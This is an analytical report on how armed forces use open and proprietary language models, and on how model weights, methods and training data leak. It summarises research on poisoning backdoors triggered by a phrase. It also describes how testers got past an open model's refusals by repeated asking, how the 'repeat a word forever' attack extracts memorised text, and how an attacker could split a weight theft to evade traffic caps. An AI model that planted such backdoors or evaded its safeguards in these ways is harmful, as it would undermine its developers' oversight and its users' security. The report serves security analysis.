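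Taken literally, the majority's definitions might even cover an ordinary software licence that limits the number of users, since it declines to allow something. A defence secretary would still have to show a national-security risk, and few would try to do so in a dispute over a licence fee. But the court said it owed the Pentagon "more deference" on such judgements, so a supplier would struggle to prove the secretary wrong. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

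CCIA isn't a neutral observer, since it backed Anthropic in court and its members sell to the government, but its concern is already affecting legal advice. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. In San Francisco, government lawyers had described a narrower ban. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said the designation under the 2010 law wouldn't stop a contractor from using Claude for other customers, or even as a general tool for writing military software. A cautious company may avoid Claude anyway, because it would lose its defence business if it guessed wrong.

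The ruling may also make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. That could hurt the Pentagon, which needs to know when a model fails at a military task. A supplier that fears being labelled a security risk has a reason not to report such a failure.

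## Which defence uses rely on open models, and which on proprietary ones?

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it controlled the supply of new Claude models. The maker of an open-weight model can't withhold it from an army that has already downloaded it. The Pentagon still uses proprietary models for most of its disclosed language work, largely because they are more capable. Open models matter most on laptops and drones that have to work offline, and in projects that retrain a model on an agency's own data.

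| Use | Type of model | Documented case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistants | Proprietary | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil | Good |
| Classified analysis | Mostly proprietary, with open models on the way | Eight companies agreed in May 2026 to put AI on secret networks | Thin: neither the models nor their tasks are public |
| Targeting software | Proprietary language models | Maven moved from Claude to ChatGPT and Grok | Good for language models, thin for image detectors |
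| Drone vision | Probably open models, retrained | Ukrainian developers adapt public models with combat footage | Thin: few makers name their model |
| Offline assistants in the field | Open | EdgeRunner 20B, built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | Good on how it works, thin on how many troops use it |
| Cyber work | Proprietary for the hardest tasks | The NSA's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos | Thin: mostly press reports |

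The first and third rows rest mainly on what Pentagon officials told Vincent. The Pentagon has published much less about where Maven's image detectors come from. A contractor can take a public detector, retrain it on secret images and keep the result to itself, so a proprietary detector may have started as an open one.

### What fits in a field computer

A model runs well only if its weights fit in the computer's working memory. N weights of b bits each take N × b / 8 bytes, since a byte has eight bits. Developers usually train with 16 bits per weight and can round each weight to 4 bits afterwards, at some cost in accuracy. At 4 bits per weight:

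- 20 billion weights need 20 × 10⁹ × 4 / 8 = 10 × 10⁹ bytes, or 10 GB.
- A trillion weights need 500 GB.

At 16 bits the same models would need 40 GB and 2,000 GB. A good laptop can hold 10 GB and have room for the text the model is processing. Holding 500 GB takes at least seven data-centre chips with 80 GB each, and the power and cooling to run them. An object detector with 20 million weights needs only 10 MB, so even a cheap drone has space for one.

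The smaller language model is also fast enough to use, since even on a MacBook Air it produces text faster than most people read. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) measured gpt-oss-20b at 23 tokens a second on that laptop and 95 on a more powerful MacBook Pro. GPT-5 produced about 155 a second through OpenAI's servers.

Armies want models that run on local computers for reasons that hardly apply to a business. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that an enemy can destroy a data centre or cut the link to it. In Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025), officials from OpenAI, Scale AI and US European Command described work on tools that run locally and draw on narrower sets of data.

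A small model does not have to be open. A company could sell the Pentagon a proprietary one for laptops, but OpenAI's February 2026 agreement for classified work rules this out for its own models. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company supplies its models only through the cloud and does not put them on edge devices, where someone might use them in autonomous lethal weapons.

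OpenAI relies heavily on that exclusion of edge deployment to keep its models from directing autonomous weapons. Its red lines include "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", but the contract wording it published is weaker. The contract forbids the models to direct such weapons independently only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't always require a person to approve each attack. Even without edge deployment, a drone with a working radio link could in principle query a model in the cloud.

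OpenAI had also published the weights of gpt-oss-20b the previous August. Anyone can install that model on an edge device, and OpenAI can't enforce a condition about edge devices on weights it has already released. The practical risk from this model may be small, because a language model is poorly suited to steering a drone.

### A laptop model against GPT-5

EdgeRunner AI, an American company, retrained gpt-oss-20b on military documents to make EdgeRunner 20B. It split the documents into chunks and had one language model summarise each document, a second write questions and answers from the chunks, and a third accept, correct or discard the results. This produced 1.6 million training records. The company then compared its model with GPT-5 on four sets of questions:

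| Test | Questions | Statistically clear results |
|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mostly infantry | 180 | EdgeRunner won at the high reasoning setting |
| Combat medic | 446 | GPT-5 won at the high setting |
| Cyber operations | 142 | None |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | GPT-5 won at the low setting, EdgeRunner at medium and high |

Each model ran at three settings for how long it reasoned before answering, which makes twelve comparisons. EdgeRunner won three, lost two and tied seven. FitzGerald and colleagues describe this as parity with GPT-5 on military tasks.

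"Parity" is too strong a word for some of those ties. On the cyber questions at the medium setting, EdgeRunner's error was 39% higher than GPT-5's, but with only 142 questions, the uncertainty was larger than the difference. A test that small can't establish that two models are equally good. The medical result is more worrying because EdgeRunner's error at the high setting was about 69% higher than GPT-5's, and medics are among the people most likely to need an answer without a connection.

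There are other reasons to be cautious about the test. EdgeRunner sells the product being tested. Three of the four question sets came from a version of the process that made the training data, although army officers vetted them and the company removed close duplicates. Another language model graded the answers. EdgeRunner published only relative errors, so a reader can't tell whether either model got most of the medical questions right, and the company keeps the questions secret for national-security reasons.

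The results are still decent evidence that retraining can put a lot of military knowledge into a model small enough for a laptop, with little loss of general ability. They provide very little evidence about whether the model could plan an operation. The comparison with GPT-5 is also dated, since that model is from August 2025.

Cost is another argument for local models. FitzGerald and colleagues estimate that asking 25 questions a working day through GPT-5's paid interface would cost $249 per person a year, or $6,273 if each question set off an agent that called the model about 15 times. For the Pentagon's three million staff, the higher figure would come to almost $19 billion a year at list prices. A model on a laptop has no charge per question, but somebody still has to buy suitable laptops and keep the model updated. Office staff with a network connection could share a cheaper model in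 a data centre.

### Public detectors in drones

In combat, open models are most likely to be used in drones, where their use is among the hardest to document. Many developers of object detectors build on YOLO ("you only look once"), a family of models that finds the objects in a picture in a single pass. Its creator, Joseph Redmon, released the code and weights. In 2020 he said he had stopped computer-vision research partly because its military applications had become impossible to ignore.

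Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, writing on Ukraine in 2025, described developers who retrain publicly available models on data from the front. Retraining takes far fewer pictures of Russian vehicles than training from random weights, because a public detector already responds to edges, wheels and shadows. Footage from the front is scarce, so the retrained weights may be secret even though the original model is free.

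The operator of such a drone needs nobody's permission to fly it, and no supplier can withdraw the model. But manufacturers rarely say which detector they use, and a public detector's popularity in laboratories is weak evidence that any particular weapon uses it.

Companies with proprietary language models are also seeking a role in military drones. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (February 2026) reported that xAI was the only frontier laboratory making a full bid in the Pentagon's contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI had joined a bid only to turn officers' spoken commands into digital instructions. It had excluded drone control and target selection, so other software would fly the aircraft.

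### Llama and its successors

Meta was the first big American company to offer an open language model for defence work. Its Llama models were already free to download, but its usage policy restricted such work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024). In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US agencies and their contractors.

*Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) gives examples of how contractors were using Llama. Oracle was using it to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Scale AI was retraining it to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Lockheed Martin (2024) had put it into a tool that searches large quantities of data on the company's own premises. Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that if America didn't set the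 worldwide standard for open models, China might.

At that time OpenAI couldn't compete for offline work because customers could reach its models only online. That changed when it released gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b, which contractors can install on air-gapped servers, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military*, an extract from a November 2025 WIRED article. NVIDIA's Nemotron models are another American option.

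Meta moved away from open weights in April 2026 when it launched Muse Spark, which Fortune (2026) described as mainly an in-house tool. It returned to them in August with Muse Glimmer, a group of open models that Meta designed to run on a laptop, according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026). Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) adds that Meta promised to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

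Open weights protect a customer from losing a model much better than they protect it from being left with an outdated one. A contractor that built a tool on Llama in 2024 kept its copy through all of this, but it had no right to a newer model, and old language models lose value quickly.

### Open models on secret networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its networks for data classified secret or higher. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, NVIDIA and Reflection. The last two develop open models. Emil Michael called open source "a new effort here at the department", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Contractors had been offering Llama to agencies since 2024, so he presumably meant the Pentagon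 was now dealing with the developers directly.

Open models may not yet be analysing secret intelligence. Some of the companies were still settling the details of their contracts, and the Pentagon gave no dates for deployment. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that the products involved are unclear, and NVIDIA sells chips and development tools as well as publishing models. In July, Senator Warren complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) that the Pentagon was telling neither Congress nor the public how it used these tools. Warren is a Democratic critic of the administration, but the Pentagon has published nothing that would answer her complaint.

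NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes Palantir's plan to run Nemotron on air-gapped government systems, where agencies could retrain it on their own data and keep the resulting weights. Makers of proprietary models also offer retraining, but typically on servers they control, and they keep the model. Who keeps the model matters greatly to an agency with secret files, because a model retrained on those files may have memorised some of them. The Palantir product is still only planned, and most of NVIDIA's examples come from civilian work such as food safety.

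Open models would make the Pentagon less reliant on a single supplier, which Michael wanted after the dispute with Anthropic. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* found preliminary evidence that open models could also help the Pentagon with cybersecurity and with keeping systems in service. But the Pentagon would still have to fit an open model into classified systems, and Defense One reported that Michael blamed that work for much of the difficulty of switching.

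For defence users, control over a model's refusals may matter as much as control over its supply. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reports obtaining documents with contract language that asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the text was a draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then retracted this within hours, so the final terms remain uncertain. The request is understandable because a soldier may have good reason to ask how to disable a vehicle or treat nerve-agent exposure, and a model trained for the public may refuse to answer either question.

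With open weights, the Pentagon's engineers could train away a model's refusals without asking its maker, including any refusals meant to prevent serious abuse. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps full control of its safeguards on classified systems and has security-cleared staff to check on them. That is considerably more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, and a customer would lose patience with it if the safeguards blocked a use the customer thought lawful.

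### Europe's dependence on suppliers

For European governments, control over a supplier also depends on its nationality. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the French company Mistral. The agreement gives the country's forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models, which will run on French infrastructure. A year earlier, Mistral had partnered with Helsing, a German maker of drones and military software, to develop models that combine images, language and action.

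Mistral publishes the weights of some models and sells others as proprietary products, and France's agreement covers both kinds. The agreement is good evidence that France wants a European supplier, but it does little to show that French troops use open models. Britain has instead chosen to pay Doubleword to provide open-weight models. Neither arrangement has produced public results from military use.

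### Chinese military use

Meta could hold Lockheed Martin to its licence, but the licence did not stop researchers linked to the Chinese military from using Llama. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built ChatBIT from an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. They had retrained the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could gather intelligence and answer questions about operations.

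Fortune (2024) noted that it was not known whether anyone was using ChatBIT. Meta called the role of one outdated American model "irrelevant", given how much China was investing and how many open models Chinese companies were releasing. Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House foreign affairs committee, took the case more seriously and saw it as China exploiting American AI for military use.

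Meta had an interest in playing it down, but later events mostly support its argument. China soon had better open models of its own. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen Chinese military tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek and one had mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms manufacturer Norinco had unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that it said could carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based planning system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds.

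A tender is stronger evidence than ChatBIT because it shows that a military buyer wanted something, but it doesn't show that a working system reached a unit. Norinco's description was advertising, and producing 10,000 assessments quickly is of little use if they are wrong.

In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services. If true, that matters for judging the company, but much less for what China's military can do. Any army, including America's, can download DeepSeek's open weights whether or not the company wants to help.

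### How far behind open models are

Cyber work gives the clearest reason to prefer a proprietary model. Last year's level of ability may be plenty for a maintenance assistant, but a cyber unit competes against people who may have this month's best model, and finding a flaw after they do can be useless.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how long open models take to match closed ones. For each open model, AISI's testers found an earlier closed model that performed about equally well and counted the months between the two releases. They tested the models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer attacks against practice networks.

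GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched models from February on the short tasks, a gap of four months. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of just under seven months. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using other organisations' data, puts the gap in general ability at four to eight months.

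The narrowing may not last. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen when they appeared in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 had matched only earlier models. AISI also treats the practice-network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. But its testers didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

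Open models were much cheaper than proprietary ones. A long attack run cost about $85 with the proprietary Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek got less far. A cyber unit might therefore use a cheap model to sort thousands of routine alerts and save the expensive one for the few that look serious.

What is publicly known of American practice fits this picture. The NSA turned to Mythos despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported in April that US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, was building systems that let operators switch between models. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, said this was "just in case our operators want an open-source made-in-China model". His remark describes an option and isn't evidence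 that the command has used such a model.

### Safeguards that anyone can remove

Removing an open model's trained refusals usually takes some retraining, but AISI's testers didn't need to retrain DeepSeek V4 Pro. When it refused a hacking task, they asked again a few times until it complied.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks. The wording of the requests may have mattered, since the model refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests. Such refusals are at most a minor nuisance for military users in any country.

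A developer can try to leave the dangerous ability out of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the weights. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

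The method has an advantage over refusals, since a user can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. But the reduction was small compared with the progress from one model to the next. Much of hacking is reading code carefully and trying things, and a model that is good at programming learns those skills from harmless material. An army with its own collection of attack techniques could also retrain the model on what Moonshot had removed. The method probably works better for skills that depend on rare facts, such as some steps in making a chemical weapon.

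### Can an army trust a model it didn't train?

Having a model's weights doesn't reveal what its maker, or someone else, trained it to do. A backdoor planted in training can stay inactive until a particular phrase appears in the input, and nobody can find it by reading the billions of numbers that make up the weights.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) tested how much bad data an attacker would need to corrupt a model. The researchers, from Anthropic, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included documents pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The models otherwise behaved normally.

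The same 250 documents poisoned both the smallest and the largest models in the study, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much text. They made up roughly 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. People had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Almost anyone could put 250 pages on the internet, but getting a developer to include them is less certain.

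A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is fairly harmless. The study doesn't establish that 250 documents could make a frontier model quietly write insecure code or misreport one side's tanks, or that such a fault would survive the later training that developers use to shape behaviour. It still makes a model's country of origin a weaker guide to its safety, because American and European models learn from the same public internet as Chinese ones, and a foreign intelligence service can publish pages that reach any of them. There is good reason to be warier of Chinese models for military work, though, since a Chinese developer under government pressure could plant a backdoor with far more freedom than an outsider.

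Retraining a downloaded model on military data might weaken a backdoor or leave it untouched, and the new owner can't easily tell which. Testers can try suspicious phrases, but they can't try them all. Searching the training data is a better check, but few developers publish theirs, and none of the three companies on GenAI.mil does so for its frontier models.

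## How do models and algorithms leak, and what protects them?

Once a company has published a model's weights, it has little reason to guard its own copies. A company that sells access to a proprietary model has to keep the weights secret for as long as they are valuable. A thief might also want its unpublished methods or training data, and a competitor can copy much of what the model does by asking it questions.

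### Routes to the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. A thief could exploit a software flaw, use a stolen password, tamper with a supplier's equipment, bribe an employee or break into the building. Attackers have already used most of these methods, though mainly against other kinds of target. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full control of a device. The methods are also largely independent, so protecting the main servers won't stop a thief who finds a copy on a less secure one.

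The known leaks of leading models were much simpler. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly online. In January 2024 Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. In both cases the company had trusted outsiders with a copy. A company that puts a proprietary model on a classified network does the same, although the people who run that network have security clearances.

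These cases are poor evidence of what foreign intelligence services do. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the most advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. A state could therefore have stolen a company's model weights without the public knowing, and perhaps without the company noticing.

Armed forces face a further risk because they lose equipment. Whoever finds an intact drone also gets the detector weights stored on it. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service took apart a Russian V2U attack drone and published details of its components, including an NVIDIA computer module. This doesn't show that anyone recovered the weights. A manufacturer can encrypt them, but the drone has to decrypt them to use them, so a well-equipped laboratory with an undamaged computer may still be able to extract them. Armed forces are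 probably safest if they don't put anything on a drone whose loss would do them serious harm.

Outsiders have also worked out part of a model without breaking in. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues targeted a model's last layer, which multiplies a list of d numbers by a large table to produce a score for each possible token. Each score list may have 50,000 or more entries, but because it is computed from only d numbers, at most d score lists can be independent of each other. The researchers collected more than d score lists through the ordinary paid interface and counted the independent ones to find d. The same lists revealed the table, apart from an unknown d × d transformation.

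They did this to two of OpenAI's smaller models for less than $20 and found that d was 1,024 for one and 2,048 for the other. The attack recovered one layer of many, so nobody could have run either model from the result. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

RAND sorts attackers by the people, time and money behind an operation, and defines a security level for each class. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same classes.

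| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of the operation | Some of the protection required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited training, several days, $1,000 | Two-step login, records of who used the weights |
| 2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million, or an employee with access | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, checks on insiders |
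| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state support | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, processors that keep weights encrypted during use |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret material |

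Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 class-4 operations a year but only a handful of class-5 ones. There are so few frontier companies that each should probably expect a class-4 operation against it. In 2024 RAND thought that level 5 was impossible with the technology then available, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national-security agencies.

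The levels are rough, since they summarise the opinions of about 30 experts. They largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed level-3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a class-5 operation. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could never be secure unless a company cut the number to a few dozen at most, and others considered that unnecessary or unworkable.

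### Why the size of the weights helps

A large model is slow to steal over a network. A trillion weights at 8 bits each make 8 × 10¹² bits, or one terabyte. The time to send them depends on the connection:

- At 1 gigabit per second, 8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.
- At 1 megabit per second, 8 × 10¹² / 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.

At the faster speed, a thief who starts in the evening finishes before the security team arrives in the morning. If the company caps outgoing traffic at the slower speed, the team has three months to notice the theft. After 30 days, the thief would have only about a third of the model file, which won't run if the team cuts off the transfer then.

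Anthropic introduced a preliminary cap of this kind in May 2025, along with a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It hopes eventually to set the cap so low that even an attacker who controls much of its network would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work within, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Rough arithmetic suggests why. Suppose a million people are using a model at once and each receives 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token. The company then has to send out 200 megabytes a second. An attacker who could disguise weights as answers across the whole service could send a terabyte in less than an hour and a half.

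But a single group of servers answering 1,000 people needs only 1.6 megabits a second, and at that speed stealing the weights takes 58 days. A cap therefore works best if each copy of the weights has its own limit. RAND's level 4 puts the limit in hardware, so that an attacker who controls the software can't remove it. Even then, an attacker who had broken into 100 groups of servers could take a different hundredth of the file from each and finish in about 14 hours. A cap also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a terabyte drive.

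### Where the companies stood in late 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who put both companies at or just below RAND's level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below it. The difference matters more for protection against criminals and dishonest employees, whom level 3 should stop, than against China's intelligence services, which it isn't designed to stop.

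The grades come from anonymous sources, but they fit other evidence. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 commentary, also placed frontier companies at about level 3. Anthropic had said that its 2025 measures, which numbered more than 100, were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

The same commentary lists several lapses. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology. In March 2026 Anthropic revealed its Mythos Preview model early because it had misconfigured a publishing system, and later that month it accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched the programme for its chosen partners. The group got to use the model, which is far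 less serious than obtaining its weights. Several of these lapses came from ordinary carelessness, so a company with some level-4 protections may still have gaps at level 2.

Plans for the higher security levels are vague. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical review of the companies' policies, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights from states, and that Anthropic had no credible plan to do so. Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than level 4. The companies may have revised these policies since.

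The delay is understandable. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes that stronger security could hurt the companies badly. Much of the harm would be lost speed, since researchers at level 4 work with restricted equipment and need several layers of approval, while a competitor at level 3 can move faster. A company also can't completely isolate a model that it sells to the public over the internet.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* therefore proposes starting with models that companies use only internally, such as versions without safeguards. This is sensible because such versions are often the most dangerous to lose, and isolating them inconveniences some staff but no customers.

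### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Limits on network traffic cannot protect a 300-word description of a new training method. The description takes up about 2,000 bytes, which would pass through the one-megabit cap in 0.016 seconds, and an engineer could explain it aloud in two minutes. Participants in a workshop run by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that even the idea behind the transformer, the design used in nearly all large language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

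Such secrets can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is a factor of about 2.8 each year. A competitor that acquired a year's worth of these methods could do as much with its existing chips as it could previously have done with nearly three times as many. It would still need the chips, the data and people able to apply the methods, whereas someone who steals a model's weights can use the model almost at once.

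Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain such secrets, many of them the same as for weights. The experts they consulted worried most about people, including employees who accidentally say too much at a conference. They rated several methods, such as using exposed passwords or approaching former employees, as feasible even for amateurs. A company's own AI tools are another possible route, since a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show one team's secret to an employee who isn't authorised to see it.

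Staff who change employers also take knowledge with them, often legally. California, where many of the leading companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A departing engineer may not take documents or disclose trade secrets, but may use general skill and experience, which can be very hard to distinguish from trade secrets. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken its secrets while preparing to join OpenAI.

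The main protection is to divide knowledge so that few people know a complete method. Level 2 limits knowledge to the teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments with their own access lists, and level 4 bans outside devices from secure research areas and restricts foreign travel. At level 5, nobody could work on the most sensitive methods from home, and some researchers might have to live on site.

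Dividing knowledge between teams can slow research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. It also can't protect a secret that anyone can infer from the finished product. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofed or radio-shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential for defending against a state. Because weights reveal some of the methods behind them, a company that protects its weights badly may lose both, even if it protects its methods well.

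### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The material concerned the supercomputers Google uses to train AI, so it was mostly engineering knowledge and didn't include model weights. The indictment says he copied text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google account. As plain text, 2,000 pages are about six megabytes, which would take 48 seconds to transfer under the one-megabit-per-second cap.

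While working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and then founded his own, Zhisuan. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Less than two weeks before he resigned in December 2023, he downloaded the files to his own computer. The FBI arrested him in March 2024.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted the former Google engineer of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Economic espionage carries a maximum of 15 years per count, compared with ten for stealing trade secrets, and requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

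Judge Vince Chhabria threw out former Google engineer Ding's economic espionage convictions on 20 August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding of no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's government, in which he described helping China get internationally competitive computing power. The judge didn't think this proved what Ding intended at the time of the thefts. He called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but upheld the trade-secret convictions.

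On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing against his conviction.

For comparison, the engineer Chenguang Gong received 46 months for stealing technology that the US government uses to detect missile launches, according to the US Department of Justice. He had pleaded guilty to a single count. Ding's short sentence may do little to deter the next insider. It is more worrying that a theft the judge considered feeble went on for almost a year at a company with some of the best security engineers in the world.

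### Training data

Training data can leak from badly protected storage. In July 2020 Microsoft's AI researchers published a link to open training data that accidentally also gave access to internal files. The security firm Wiz found the mistake in June 2023, by which time the link exposed 38 terabytes.

Training data can also leak through the model. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while the model stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced passages it had memorised in training. They recovered more than 10,000 of these passages for about $200. OpenAI blocked this attack, but the model's weights still contained the passages.

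Filters can catch known tricks, and developers can remove duplicates from the training data, since models are more likely to memorise repeated text. Neither step is guaranteed to prevent leaks. If an intelligence agency retrains a model on secret reports, it should therefore restrict the model to people cleared for all of those reports, which makes it much less useful for sharing information.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

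A developer can distil a model without seeing its weights, by sending it many prompts and saving the answers. The developer then trains a second model on these prompts and answers, adjusting its weights to make it more likely to give the saved answer to each prompt. The second model acquires some of the first one's abilities, though usually in a weaker form and only in the areas the prompts covered.

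Distillation doesn't need an enormous number of examples. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several small open models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with its own R1 model, which made the small models much better at mathematics. Many companies use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own products.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The companies reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' prompts with other customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half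 its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which is more useful for training another model than the answer alone. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

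In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list and named GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models copied. The agencies say that China's government probably knew about the copying, and that distillation is the "core" of these companies' strategy.

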